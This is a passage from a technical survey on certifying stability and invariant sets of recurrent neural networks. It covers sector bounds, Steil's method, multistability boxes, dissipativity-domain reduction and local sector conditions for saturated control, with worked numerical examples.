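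The matrix inequality of the previous section gives the same result after two changes: deviations from x̄ replace the state, and a slope k replaces the slope 1 of the sector's upper line. For an interval of radius r and inputs up to ū, the condition becomes

4k²/(1 − α) + k²ū²/(αr²) ≤ 1.

With k = 0.211, r = ū = 0.3 and α = 1/3, the left side is 9k², or about 0.40.

The sector also shows why the proof can't extend to all states. Without inputs the bound is |e⁺| ≤ 2k|e|, which proves convergence only if k is below 0.5. The origin is also an equilibrium, so the line from it to (1.915, 0.9575) has a slope of exactly 0.5. Any sector narrow enough to prove convergence therefore stops being valid before the pre-activation reaches 0. A sector around this point that covers the whole graph needs a k of about 0.60.

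### How large an input the memory tolerates

Consider any interval from a positive number a up to 1 or beyond. No state can leave at the top, because tanh stays below 1. Since tanh is increasing, the worst case at the bottom is x = a with u = −ū, and the interval is invariant exactly when tanh(2a − ū) ≥ a. Solving for the input gives

ū ≤ 2a − artanh(a),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The right side is largest at a = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707, where it equals √2 − artanh(1/√2) ≈ 0.533. Invariant intervals on the positive side therefore exist for input bounds up to about 0.533 and for no larger ones.

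For each smaller input bound, the lower end can lie anywhere between the two positive equilibria that the network has under the constant input −ū.

| Input bound ū | Lowest possible end a (unstable equilibrium) | Highest possible end a (stable equilibrium) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.946 |
| 0.3 | 0.311 | 0.908 |
| 0.5 | 0.585 | 0.802 |
| 0.533 | 0.707 | 0.707 |

A low end gives a large set of safe initial states, and a high end gives a tight bound on where the state can go. As ū grows, the two equilibria approach each other and merge at ū = 0.533. Under a stronger constant negative input, only the equilibrium near −1 remains, and every trajectory converges to it.

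With u = −0.6 and a start at 0.9575, the state is about 0.15 after 11 steps and about −0.30 after 12. If the input then returns to zero, the state settles at −0.9575 and the bit has flipped. If the input had stopped one step earlier, the state would have returned to 0.9575. Inputs within the limit of 0.533 cannot flip the bit however long they last, and a short burst above the limit may not flip it either.

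The same neuron appears in Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, as the smallest network that can store a bit. They state that an input threshold h* exists below which the sign never changes, and that it grows with the recurrent weight w. Repeating the calculation above for a general w > 1 gives

h* = √(w(w − 1)) − artanh √(1 − 1/w),

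which is about 0.078 for w = 1.25, 0.533 for w = 2 and 1.30 for w = 3. In one of their training experiments the recurrent weight was 1.25 and the noise had a variance of 0.2, hence a standard deviation of about 0.45. Typical noise was thus several times the threshold, and no worst-case bound could have guaranteed the memory.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound for networks of any size. It applies to a network written so that the input is added after the nonlinear map, provided the map's derivative has norm at most λ < 1 throughout a ball of radius R around the undisturbed trajectory. Inputs of size below (1 − λ)R then cannot push the state out of the ball. For the neuron with weight 2, the best choice of R, about 0.59, gives an input limit of about 0.299, little more than half the true limit. Much of the gap arises because the bound uses the steepest slope anywhere in the ball, while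 the re-centred sector uses the average slope between the equilibrium and the worst point.

On the interval from 0.6575 to 1.2575 with |u| ≤ 0.3, the slope of the map is at most 0.82. Two copies of the network that start at different points in the interval and receive the same inputs therefore get at least 18 per cent closer at each step. The state gradually loses information about where in the interval it started, but still shows which side it is on. *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (2020) proves a general result of this kind, giving conditions under which a set contains exactly one complete response to an input sequence and every trajectory in the set approaches it. The contraction also makes training harder, because the influence of an early state on a later one shrinks at the same rate, and Bengio and colleagues show that the gradients needed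 for training vanish with it.

### Steil's method for larger networks

In 2000, Steil, in *Local input-output stability of recurrent networks with time-varying weights*, applied the re-centred sector to networks with many neurons. He wanted to rule out switching between basins altogether. A network that should turn an input signal into a definite output signal fails if a large input moves it to another basin, because the same input then produces a different output. His networks run in continuous time,

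dx/dt = −Dx + Wφ(x) + u(t),

where D is a positive diagonal matrix. The activation function acts directly on the state, so each state variable is also a pre-activation. The weights may vary as well, through noise or continued training. Steil represents each varying weight by two extra feedback gains and treats the allowed range of each gain as a further sector.

The method moves the origin to a nonzero equilibrium x̄. For each neuron, the graph of the activation function, seen from its equilibrium point, must lie between the horizontal axis and a line of slope kᵢ. Steil then applies the multivariable Popov criterion, a stability test for a linear system with sector-bounded feedback. The test is a condition at every frequency, and the Kalman–Yakubovich lemma converts it into one linear matrix inequality. With fixed weights, the inequality requires the matrix

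```
(  DH + HD          HW + P − DQ        )
(  WᵀH + P − QD     2PK⁻¹ − QW − WᵀQ   )
```

to be positive definite. Here K is the diagonal matrix of the slopes kᵢ, H is an unknown positive definite matrix, and P and Q are unknown diagonal matrices of multipliers.

The matrix corresponds to a Lyapunov function with two parts. Writing x̂ = x − x̄ and φ̂ for the re-centred activation function, it is

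V = x̂ᵀHx̂ + 2 Σ qᵢ ∫ φ̂ᵢ(s) ds,

with each integral running from 0 to x̂ᵢ. If Q = 0, only the quadratic part remains and the level sets are ellipsoids. The integral terms change their shape and can yield a proof where no ellipsoid does. They rely on an activation function that doesn't change over time, so Steil sets their multipliers to zero for the gains that represent varying weights.

A solver then searches for the largest slopes kᵢ for which the inequality has a solution. Each kᵢ must be at least the slope of the activation function at the equilibrium, or the sector bound would fail right next to the equilibrium. A wider sector allows larger inputs because its steeper line stays above the re-centred graph over a longer range.

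To find inputs that keep the state in that range, Steil expands the activation function φ in a Taylor series around x̄ and finds a quadratic Lyapunov function for the linear part. The Lyapunov function's derivative is negative when the second derivative of φ and the input are both small enough.

His test case was a fully connected network of 20 tanh neurons, trained on the Roessler system, three differential equations with chaotic solutions. Two of the three variables were the input, and the network had to reproduce the third, which stays small most of the time and then rises in sudden peaks. The trained network followed it closely, with small errors at the peaks. Training had driven many neurons into saturation, so they acted as a kind of bias. At the zero-input equilibrium, the output neuron was at 0 and the other 19 all had absolute values above 4.7.

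At 4.7 the slope of tanh is about 0.0003, so Steil sets the first derivative to zero for these 19 neurons and the second derivative to zero for all neurons. Each saturated neuron then behaves like dx̂ᵢ/dt = −x̂ᵢ + uᵢ, and its deviation can't grow beyond the largest input. The admissible input is therefore the distance from the equilibrium to the point where the sector's upper line meets the graph of tanh again. The optimisation gave this line a slope of about 0.07. From an equilibrium at 4.7, it meets the graph at about 0.94, which allows inputs up to about 3.76. Steil reports that all inputs in the experiment were small enough.

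The matrix inequality proves stability as long as the state stays where the sectors hold, but the bound on the inputs that is supposed to keep it there is approximate. The Taylor series describes tanh near 4.7, where the slope is less than a thousandth of its value at 0.94, about 0.46. At 0.94 the neuron's output has dropped from 1.00 to 0.74, and the weights carry this change to other neurons as an additional input that the calculation leaves out. There is also a gap at the output neuron, which sits at 0, where tanh has slope 1. Steil's Lyapunov function for the linear part (the sum of the squared deviations) therefore works only if that neuron's outgoing weights are small enough, and he doesn't check this condition.

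A rigorous version would subtract the effect of the recurrent connections from the 3.76. For a saturated neuron i, this effect is at most 0.26 times the sum of the absolute weights from all saturated neurons, including i itself, plus the absolute weight from the output neuron, whose tanh can change by up to 1. If the result is positive, it is a proven input limit for neuron i, but large weights may make it zero or negative. Local certificates from 2025 and 2026 instead bound the inputs and the sector range in a single set of matrix inequalities.

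### Boxes that count and separate equilibria

While Steil studied one equilibrium at a time, another line of work asked how many a network has and which states lead to each. Cheng and colleagues study the equation

dxᵢ/dt = −bᵢxᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ g(xⱼ) + Jᵢ,

with constant inputs Jᵢ and an increasing activation function g that takes values between 0 and 1. They consider each neuron on its own and treat the signals from all the others as an unknown term whose size is at most the sum of the absolute weights. The rate of change of xᵢ then lies between two curves that depend only on xᵢ.

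The construction works if the neuron's weight on itself is strong enough for each curve to fall, rise and fall again, and the unknown term is small enough for both curves to cross zero three times. For each neuron, the crossings of the two curves pair up into a left, a middle and a right interval, and the intervals of all n neurons combine into 3ⁿ boxes. Each box contains an equilibrium by Brouwer's theorem, which states that a continuous map of a box into itself has a fixed point. Under a further condition on the slopes of g, the 2ⁿ equilibria with no coordinate in a middle interval are stable.

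The stable equilibria have associated invariant sets. Each choice of a side for every neuron defines a region, which consists of all states with each xᵢ beyond a threshold on its chosen side. At the threshold, xᵢ moves back towards its chosen side even under the worst signals from the other neurons, so no trajectory leaves the region. This gives 2ⁿ invariant regions, each an unbounded box. The proof of invariance also covers networks whose signals arrive with a delay.

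One of their examples has two neurons, b = (1, 3), self-weights 18 and 30, cross-weights of 5, J = (−9, −15) and a delay of 10. It has nine equilibria, four of them exponentially stable, and 56 simulated trajectories all converged to these four. Suitable thresholds are ±1.763 for x₁ and ±1.444 for x₂. Even in the worst case, the first neuron's state moves back from its threshold at a speed of 1.72, and the second's at 4.09. The theorem assumes constant inputs, but the state also cannot cross a threshold under disturbances of at most 1.72 on the first neuron and 4.08 on the second, however they vary over time. *Multi-almost periodicity and invariant basins of general neural networks* (2009) proves that 2ⁿ box-shaped regions are invariant for time-varying inputs that nearly repeat themselves.

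The numbers of equilibria and of stable equilibria grow with the number of bends in the activation function. The review *Neural network models* (2023) gives (2r + 1)ⁿ equilibria, (r + 1)ⁿ of them stable, for piecewise linear functions with 2r corners. *Multistability of recurrent neural networks with time-varying delays* (2010) proves a sufficient condition for (4k − 1)ⁿ equilibria, (2k)ⁿ of them stable, which are the same counts with r = 2k − 1. A network with 20 neurons and r = 1 has about 3.5 billion equilibria, about a million of them stable. Cheng's conditions establish all of them with a few inequalities per neuron.

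The states of networks with ReLU-type activation functions may grow without bound, so Yi and colleagues first derive conditions, based on inhibition between neurons, under which trajectories stay bounded. They then bound a set that attracts all trajectories and give conditions under which every trajectory converges to an equilibrium. Yi and Tan (2004) do the same for discrete-time networks in *Multistability of discrete-time recurrent neural networks with unsaturating piecewise linear activation functions*.

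All the 3ⁿ and 2ⁿ results of Cheng and colleagues rest on neurons that can each hold a bit alone. A trained network may instead store the bit in a loop. Take

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 2 tanh(x₂),  dx₂/dt = −x₂ + 2 tanh(x₁).

Neither neuron has a weight on itself, so the conditions fail. The network still has two stable equilibria, at (1.915, 1.915) and (−1.915, −1.915).

### An exact test for a box around one equilibrium

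In 2003, Matcovschi and Pastravanu's *Refined Qualitative Analysis for a Class of Neural Networks* gave a test that covers such loops. The test applies to a box around one equilibrium x̄, not necessarily centred on it. The box is invariant if and only if the dynamics don't point outwards on any face. The test checks the lower face of neuron i with every other neuron at the end of its range that pushes xᵢ down hardest, which is the lower end if the weight from that neuron is positive and the upper end if it is negative. The activation functions never decrease, so this corner is the worst case, and since it belongs to the box, the test is exact. It needs one inequality per face, or 2n for n neurons.

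For the two-neuron loop, let both lower faces be at c > 0. The worst case on either face is when the other neuron is also at c, so the condition is c ≤ 2 tanh(c), which holds for every c up to 1.915. The boxes can therefore extend almost to the unstable equilibrium at the origin. With an input of size at most ū on each neuron, the condition becomes ū ≤ 2 tanh(c) − c. The right side has the same maximum as for the single neuron with weight 2, 0.533 at c ≈ 0.88, because the two networks have the same equilibrium equation.

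Matcovschi and Pastravanu also give a simpler test that replaces each activation function with its steepest slope. The inequalities are then linear, so a box that satisfies them can be enlarged by any factor and still satisfy them. If the inequalities hold strictly, the boxes shrink onto x̄ and every trajectory converges to it. The impossibility argument shows that no network with several equilibria can pass the strict linear test, so a local result must use the actual shape of the activation function.

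### What boxes and ellipsoids can each show

For a single neuron, the main difference between a box and an ellipsoid is that an ellipsoid centred at x̄ must extend equally far on both sides, so the nearer edge of the basin limits it in both directions. A box can extend further on the side where the basin is wider. The regions of Cheng and colleagues even extend to infinity.

Boxes work well for many neurons when each neuron has its own input. For n separate copies of x⁺ = tanh(2x + u), each starting at 0.9575 with its own input of size at most 0.5, the product of the n invariant intervals is an invariant box for any n. An ellipsoid centred at the equilibrium with its axes along the coordinates must contain the point where every neuron is 0.156 below its equilibrium value, because the inputs can take all neurons to about 0.802 at once. This requires at least one half-length of 0.156·√n or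 more. But no half-length can exceed about 0.372, because an input of −0.5 could carry a neuron below 0.585 to the negative side. For six neurons the required half-length is already 0.38, so with six or more neurons the bits are all safe but no such ellipsoid can prove it.

Ellipsoids do better when the state spirals towards the equilibrium. Consider

x₁⁺ = tanh(0.636(x₁ − x₂)),  x₂⁺ = tanh(0.636(x₁ + x₂)).

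Before tanh acts, each step turns the state by 45 degrees and multiplies its length by 0.9. Since tanh only shrinks each coordinate toward zero, every disc around the origin is invariant. A small square isn't, because a step moves its corner (r, r) to a point whose second coordinate is close to 1.27r. A centred square becomes invariant only at a half-width of about 0.73, where the saturation of tanh offsets this growth. This network has a single equilibrium, but the same problem affects small boxes around any equilibrium that trajectories approach in such a spiral. A polytope with slanted faces can avoid this, but it requires more inequalities.

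## From 2003: shrinking an outer bound on the reachable states

Matcovschi and Pastravanu's test requires a box that has already been proposed. In the same year, Barabanov and Prokhorov (2003), in *A new method for stability analysis of nonlinear discrete-time systems*, published a procedure that constructs the sets itself. It starts from a set known to contain all later states, bounds where one step of the network can take that set, discards everything outside this bound and repeats. They called the procedure reduction of dissipativity domain, where a dissipativity domain here means a region that every trajectory enters and then never leaves. They used it mainly to prove that a recurrent network converges to one equilibrium from every starting point.

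### The iteration for polytopes

Without inputs, the network is x⁺ = F(x). Barabanov and Singh (2015), in *Stability of Discrete Time Recurrent Neural Networks and Nonlinear optimization problems*, give a general form of the iteration. For polytopes, it works as follows.

1. Choose a polytope D₀ that F maps into itself. For a plain tanh network the box [−1, 1]ⁿ will do.
2. Choose directions l₁, …, lₘ, one for each face of the next polytope.
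3. For each direction, compute αⱼ, the largest value of lⱼᵀF(x) over all x in the current polytope Dₖ.
4. Let Dₖ₊₁ be the part of Dₖ in which lⱼᵀx ≤ αⱼ for every j.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the polytope is small enough or stops shrinking.

If the network has inputs, the maximum in step 3 also ranges over all allowed inputs.

Every polytope in the sequence is an invariant set. By construction, F maps Dₖ into Dₖ₊₁, which is part of Dₖ, so F maps Dₖ into itself. One can therefore stop at any step and still have a valid result. But a trajectory that starts in D₀ is certain to be in Dₖ only from step k onwards. A safety proof for all times therefore needs either the initial states to lie in Dₖ or a separate check of the first k steps, for example by unrolling the network.

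For the neuron x⁺ = tanh(0.5x + u) with |u| ≤ 0.2, the polytopes are intervals |x| ≤ r, and each step replaces r with tanh(0.5r + 0.2). Starting from 1, the bound falls to 0.604, 0.464, 0.407 and 0.383, and approaches the true limit of 0.365. After four steps it is below the semidefinite program's best bound of 0.4, because the iteration evaluates tanh itself.

### Two neurons that no global sector can handle

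The network

x₁⁺ = tanh(2x₁ − 4x₂),  x₂⁺ = tanh(x₁ − 2x₂)

is the earlier example of a stable network without a global-sector certificate. Both neurons respond to the same quantity s = x₁ − 2x₂, which the iteration can use as one of its directions. The faces then bound |x₁|, |x₂| and |s|. One step takes s to −2t³/(1 + t²), where t = tanh(s). The size of this expression grows with |s|, so all three maxima occur where |s| is largest.

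| Step | Bound on \|x₁\| | Bound on \|x₂\| | Bound on \|x₁ − 2x₂\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.963 | 0.757 | 0.552 |
| 3 | 0.802 | 0.502 | 0.202 |
| 4 | 0.384 | 0.200 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.000007 |

If c is a bound on |s|, the next bound is at most 2c³, so the polytopes shrink to the origin and the network is globally stable. For most networks no such formula is available, and a computation that stops after finitely many steps leaves a small polytope instead of a point. A local Lyapunov function can then complete the proof. Every trajectory enters the last polytope, so if we can use the function to show that every state in it converges to the equilibrium, then every trajectory converges too.

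The result depends heavily on the choice of directions. With only the four faces of a box, the bound for the same network stops shrinking almost at once, at |x₁| ≤ 1.000 and |x₂| ≤ 0.995. The box includes states in which both neurons are large with opposite signs. In those states s can be almost 3, so the next state can be almost as large as the current one. In this example the useful direction is parallel to the rows of the weight matrix.

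Barabanov and Singh state that suitable linear faces exist whenever the network has a convex (bowl-shaped) Lyapunov function. Quadratic Lyapunov functions are convex, so for a network without inputs, some choice of faces can prove everything they can. Their statement doesn't specify which faces these are or how many a given network needs.

### Why placing a face is difficult

Step 3 hides most of the work. For a plain network with activation φ, it is convenient to track the pre-activation y = Wx, or Wx + b if there is a bias. Its next value is Wφ(y), plus the same constant b. The quantity to maximise for a direction l is then, up to a constant,

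f(y) = c₁φ(y₁) + … + cₙφ(yₙ),  with c = Wᵀl.

Maximising a function over a polytope is a convex problem if the function is concave, meaning that its graph curves downwards everywhere. A hill-climbing solver then can't stop at a local maximum lower than the global one. But tanh curves downwards for positive arguments and upwards for negative ones, and a negative coefficient reverses this. Almost every polytope around the origin contains some points where the argument is positive and others where it is negative.

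The maximum lies on the boundary, because the slope of tanh is never zero and so some small move from any interior point increases f. Singh studied f on the boundary in the 2015 paper with Barabanov and in his thesis, *Optimization Problems Arising in Stability Analysis of Discrete Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Singh, 2016). The main theorem is that f has at most one local maximum on any hyperplane, and each face lies in a hyperplane, the flat surface aᵀy = b. The theorem requires φ to be odd, increasing, bounded and ever flatter away from zero, as tanh is, and adds four technical conditions on the inverse of φ's slope. It doesn't cover ReLU, which is neither odd nor bounded.

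The proof begins by changing the signs of coordinates so that every cⱼ is positive. If two entries of a then have opposite signs, the two corresponding coordinates can increase together without leaving the hyperplane, and f has no maximum on it. Otherwise all entries of a can be taken as positive. At a local maximum, at most one coordinate can be negative, because f curves upwards along negative coordinates, and with two of them it would increase in some direction within the hyperplane. This leaves n + 1 of the 2ⁿ sign patterns, or 21 out of about a million for 20 neurons. At a local maximum, cⱼφ′(yⱼ) = βaⱼ for some number β and every j. Since φ′(yⱼ) determines the size of yⱼ and the pattern gives its sign, β is the only unknown within each pattern. Barabanov and Singh then show that each pattern contains at most one maximum and that no two patterns both contain one.

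A face of a polytope is only a bounded piece of its hyperplane, however, and further local maxima can occur at its edges and corners. For example, suppose f = 2 tanh(y₁) + tanh(y₂) on the parallelogram |y₁| ≤ 2, |2y₁ + y₂| ≤ 0.5. On the line 2y₁ + y₂ = 0.5, the only local maximum is at (1/6, 1/6), where f is about 0.495. The true maximum over the parallelogram is about 0.930, at the corner (2, −3.5). A solver that climbs from the origin stops at (1/6, 1/6), where f is little more than half the true maximum. A complete search therefore has to cover the corners and lower-dimensional faces too, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

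If the solver misses the true maximum, the new face cuts off states that the network can reach. The next polytope is then too small, and the maxima computed over it may also be too low. In the worst case, the polytopes shrink to one equilibrium of a network that has others, and the computation wrongly appears to prove global stability.

Any upper bound on the maximum, however, keeps the argument valid. F still maps Dₖ into Dₖ₊₁ if a face lies further out than necessary, and the only drawback is that the polytopes shrink more slowly or stop shrinking earlier. The crudest bound treats each neuron separately. On the parallelogram, y₂ can be as large as 4.5, which gives a bound of 2 tanh(2) + tanh(4.5), about 2.93, more than three times the true maximum. Splitting the polytope into pieces and bounding f on each piece gives a tighter bound but takes more computation. A reliable one-step check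 of the final polytope can also establish that it is invariant, even if earlier steps contained errors, but it can't establish that all trajectories enter the polytope.

### When the polytopes stop shrinking

Step 4 can never remove an equilibrium in Dₖ, because an equilibrium is its own next state. The same holds for a repeating cycle of states. If a network has several equilibria or oscillates, the polytopes cannot shrink to a single point.

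For the one-bit memory x⁺ = tanh(2x), the iteration stalls at |x| ≤ 0.9575, the interval between the two stable equilibria. It gives the same interval for the neuron x⁺ = tanh(−2x), which has a single, unstable equilibrium at 0 and alternates between about 0.9575 and −0.9575. The interval is a correct outer bound in both cases, but one can't tell from it whether a pair of stable equilibria or a cycle prevents further shrinking. The iteration can also stall when the network is globally stable but the directions are badly chosen, as in the two-neuron network with box faces. A stall alone is therefore not evidence of instability. A second equilibrium or a cycle would be evidence, but one has to look for these separately.

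The stalled set for the one-bit memory contains both signs, so it can't be used to show that the state keeps its sign. But the iteration can start from a local set instead of a global one. With inputs of size at most 0.1, the interval from 0.5 to 1 is invariant, as the introduction to invariant sets showed. Starting there, the iteration raises the lower end to 0.716, 0.870 and 0.927, and converges to the interval from 0.946 to 0.966. Every state that starts in the first interval therefore keeps the bit and ends up in the final one. The local starting set has to be found by some other method.

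### Faster versions with ellipsoidal boundaries

*Global stability analysis using the method of Reduction Of Dissipativity Domain* (Jafari and Hagan, 2011) modified the original linear-boundary algorithm to make it converge faster. *Stability analysis of recurrent neural-based controllers* (Jafari, 2012), a dissertation that Hagan supervised, added two versions with curved boundaries. The ellipsoidal version approximates the reachable set with quadratic functions, and the hybrid version switches between ellipsoidal and linear modes in either direction.

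Curved boundaries help most when trajectories spiral. In the two-neuron spiral of the previous section, an iteration with only box faces stalls at a half-width of 0.73, but a circular boundary shrinks by at least a tenth at every step, so a single inequality proves convergence. The maximisation is still not convex in general, because the quadratic function is also evaluated at the next state, which is computed with tanh.

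Jafari (2023), in *Stability Analysis of Recurrent-Neural-Based Controllers Using Dissipativity Domain*, compared the versions with the original 2003 algorithm. The improved linear version was 16 times as fast on both stable and unstable systems. The ellipsoidal version was 75 times as fast on stable systems and 190 times as fast on unstable ones, and the hybrid was 95 and 112 times as fast. The hybrid therefore beat the ellipsoidal version only on stable systems, although the dissertation had found the hybrid generally the fastest and most consistent.

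The gain can be much smaller on individual problems. In one of Jafari's examples, all three newer versions detected stability, the improved linear one in 302 seconds and the other two in 282 seconds each. The ellipsoidal boundary therefore cut the running time by about 7 per cent, compared with the almost fivefold speed-up expected from the overall figures for stable systems. The speed-ups are also measured against a slow baseline, and they don't show how running time grows with the number of neurons.

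### Compared with solving once for an ellipsoid

Barabanov and Singh argue for the iteration on the grounds that older tests give weak results. They consider the NLq test weaker than the circle criterion, the standard stability test for systems with sector-bounded nonlinearities. The circle criterion still uses only the sector bounds. They also point out that some stable systems have no quadratic Lyapunov function. The iteration avoids both limits by using the actual activation function and polytopes. Nguyen notes that it also handles nonzero biases.

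The global matrix inequality has no solution for the accumulator x⁺ = x − 0.5 tanh(x) + u with |u| ≤ 0.2, but the iteration can bound its state starting from an interval |x| ≤ r of any size. Each step replaces r with r − 0.5 tanh(r) + 0.2, which lowers a large r by about 0.3, and r approaches the true limit of 0.424.

The semidefinite program, however, has a definite stopping point. It is convex, so a solver can't get stuck at a local optimum that isn't global, and anyone can check the result by testing whether one matrix is positive semidefinite. Solving it also determines the ellipsoid's shape, whereas somebody has to supply the directions for the iteration. With 50 directions and 40 steps, the iteration requires 2,000 non-convex maximisations, and the claim that every trajectory reaches the final polytope depends on all of them.

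Networks with linear terms or ReLU activations don't automatically provide a box to start from, but the iteration can use an ellipsoid from a semidefinite program as D₀. In the example with weight 0.5, the iteration shrinks the ellipsoid |x| ≤ 0.4 to |x| ≤ 0.380 after one step and to |x| ≤ 0.371 after two.

*Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) also uses a nested set recursion, but for control design. It covers ReLU networks that model a plant, with limits on both the state and the control input. The recursion is meant to find a control invariant set, in which every state has at least one allowed control input that keeps the next state inside. In Barabanov and Prokhorov's setting nobody chooses the inputs, so the next state must stay inside the set for every possible input.

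## 2005 to 2021: local sector bounds from saturated control to neural networks

In his local proof, Steil could only estimate which inputs keep the state where his sector bounds hold. Control engineers had the same difficulty with saturated actuators, such as motors with a maximum torque. They solved it with a semidefinite program that proves a set of states is invariant and ensures that the sector bounds hold throughout it. Around 2020, researchers applied this approach to control loops that contain neural networks.

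### The circular requirement

A local sector bound for neuron i holds while its pre-activation vᵢ satisfies |vᵢ| ≤ v̄ᵢ, so a proof that an ellipsoid is invariant can use the bound only if vᵢ stays in that interval at every step. But vᵢ stays there because the state stays in the ellipsoid, which is the claim being proved.

Induction resolves the circularity if the ellipsoid E(S) has two properties, each of which concerns a single step:

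1. Every state in E(S) gives pre-activations inside their intervals.
2. Whenever the local sector inequalities hold, V(x) = xᵀS⁻¹x does not increase in the next step.

If the state is in E(S) at some step, the sector inequalities hold at that step by the first property. The next state is then also in E(S) by the second property, and the same argument applies at every later step.

For v = Cx, the largest value of |vᵢ| over the ellipsoid is √(CᵢSCᵢᵀ), where Cᵢ is row i of C. The first property therefore requires CᵢSCᵢᵀ ≤ v̄ᵢ² for every neuron, which is linear in S. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, work with P = S⁻¹ instead. By the Schur complement, the requirement is then that the matrix

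```
( v̄ᵢ²   Cᵢ )
( Cᵢᵀ    P )
```

be positive semidefinite. Geometrically, it keeps the ellipsoid between the two parallel planes vᵢ = v̄ᵢ and vᵢ = −v̄ᵢ. The underlying lemma comes from a 1998 paper by Hindi and Boyd on linear systems with saturation.

Without inputs, the second property does not limit the size of the ellipsoid, because multiplying S and the inverses of the sector multipliers by the same positive number preserves the decrease condition. For the network x⁺ = 1.5x − tanh(x) from the introduction to sector bounds, the local sector for |x| ≤ 1 proves that V decreases for every choice of S, even though states with |x| above about 1.92 diverge. The containment inequality adds the missing limit, S ≤ 1.

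If V need not be quadratic, a decrease inside a region may not even prove stability. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) gives the example x⁺ = 2x with V(x) = (x² − 4)²/5. This V decreases at every step from a nonzero state with |x| ≤ 0.5, although the state doubles, because V has a local maximum at 0. Its minima are at ±2, so every nonempty sublevel set contains those two points and none fits inside the region where the decrease holds. The paper describes a second semidefinite program that existing methods use to find the largest sublevel set inside the region.

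### Slopes of tanh around zero

For |v| ≤ v̄, the ratio tanh(v)/v lies between tanh(v̄)/v̄ and 1. On [−1, 1], the slopes therefore lie in [0.762, 1], compared with [0, 1] for the global sector. The local bound raises the lower slope but leaves the upper slope at 1, because tanh is tangent to the upper line at the origin.

The upper slope bound is also tighter around a saturated equilibrium. The table compares the sector around zero with the sector re-centred around 1.915, the pre-activation at the positive equilibrium of the one-bit memory x⁺ = tanh(2x).

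| Half-width of the interval | Slopes around 0 | Slopes around 1.915 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.997 to 1 | 0.076 to 0.092 |
| 0.5 | 0.924 to 1 | 0.053 to 0.138 |
| 1 | 0.762 to 1 | 0.037 to 0.234 |
| 2 | 0.482 to 1 | 0.021 to 0.521 |

For tanh, Yin and colleagues give a formula for the lower slope around any equilibrium and use 1 as the upper slope, noting that it can be tightened. The memory needs this tightening to bring the upper slope below 0.5, since a sector with upper slope 1 allows deviations to double at every step.

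A larger lower slope helps when the state stays bounded only because of the activation function. The accumulator x⁺ = x − 0.5 tanh(x) + u with |u| ≤ 0.2 had no global certificate. While |x| ≤ 1, tanh(x) is at least 0.762 times x in size, so a step keeps at most 0.619 of the state and adds at most 0.2. The interval |x| ≤ 1 is therefore invariant, and so is |x| ≤ 0.525, since 0.619·0.525 + 0.2 = 0.525. On this shorter interval the lower slope is 0.917, which proves a bound of 0.436. Repeating the calculation on each new interval brings the bound closer to the true limit of 0.424.

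The lower slope also makes it possible to certify the stable two-neuron network with x₁⁺ = tanh(2x₁ − 4x₂) and x₂⁺ = tanh(x₁ − 2x₂). If the neurons have gains γ₁ and γ₂, one step multiplies s = x₁ − 2x₂ by 2(γ₁ − γ₂). Under the global sector, this factor can be as large as 2. While both pre-activations are below 1.915 in magnitude, both gains are above 0.5, so the factor is below 1 in magnitude and a quadratic certificate exists.

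If a plain tanh network is unstable when linearised at zero, a proof based on a local sector around zero cannot work. Every such sector contains φ(v) = v, so the proof would also have to cover the unstable linear system.

### A free matrix for saturated actuators

A saturated actuator receives a command y and delivers sat(y), which equals y between −1 and 1 and stays at the nearer limit outside this range. The dead zone dz(y) = y − sat(y) is the part of the command that the actuator can't deliver. While the actuator is at its limit, a controller with an integrator keeps accumulating error, an effect called windup. Anti-windup schemes feed dz(y) back to the controller as a correction.

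Gomes da Silva and Tarbouriech (2005), in *Antiwindup design with guaranteed regions of stability*, choose the strength of this correction so as to enlarge the certified part of the basin of attraction. Their main tool is now known as the generalised sector condition. For a command y = Cx, a diagonal matrix W with positive entries and any matrix H of the same size as C,

dz(y)ᵀW(sat(y) + Hx) ≥ 0 whenever ‖Hx‖∞ ≤ 1,

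where ‖Hx‖∞ is the largest absolute value among the entries of Hx.

Gomes da Silva and Tarbouriech, in *Anti-Windup Design with Guaranteed Regions of Stability for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, prove an equivalent form component by component. If |yᵢ| ≤ 1, the dead zone is zero and so is the product. If yᵢ > 1, the dead zone is positive and sat(yᵢ) = 1, so sat(yᵢ) + (Hx)ᵢ ≥ 0 because (Hx)ᵢ ≥ −1. The case yᵢ < −1 follows by symmetry.

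The matrix H sets the strength of the inequality and the region where it holds. With H = 0, the inequality is the global sector bound, which is valid for every state. With H = −C, it holds where no command exceeds its limit, and there it forces the dead zone to be zero, so the loop is linear. Each row of H can lie between these extremes or point in a direction unrelated to the corresponding row of C.

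The older local sector bound corresponds to H = −(I − Λ)C, where Λ is a diagonal matrix with one adjustable number per actuator. The matrix inequalities then contain products of Λ and S, so they aren't linear, and engineers had to fix one unknown while solving for the other. With a free H, the substitution L = HS removes the products. La Bella and colleagues state the result for a recurrent network whose activation function is sat, and credit it to work by Massimetti and others from 2009. For x⁺ = Ax + D·sat(Cx), the matrix

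```
(     S         −(CS + L)ᵀ    S(A + DC)ᵀ )
( −(CS + L)         2U           −UDᵀ    )
( (A + DC)S        −DU             S     )
```

must be positive definite, and for each row Lᵢ of L the matrix

```
(  S    Lᵢᵀ )
(  Lᵢ    1  )
```

must be positive semidefinite. The first condition makes V decrease, and the second keeps the ellipsoid inside the region ‖Hx‖∞ ≤ 1. Setting L = 0 gives the global test, which requires both A and A + DC to be stable. With L free, stability of A + DC is enough, because the choice L = −CS reduces the problem to the linear region and S can be small.

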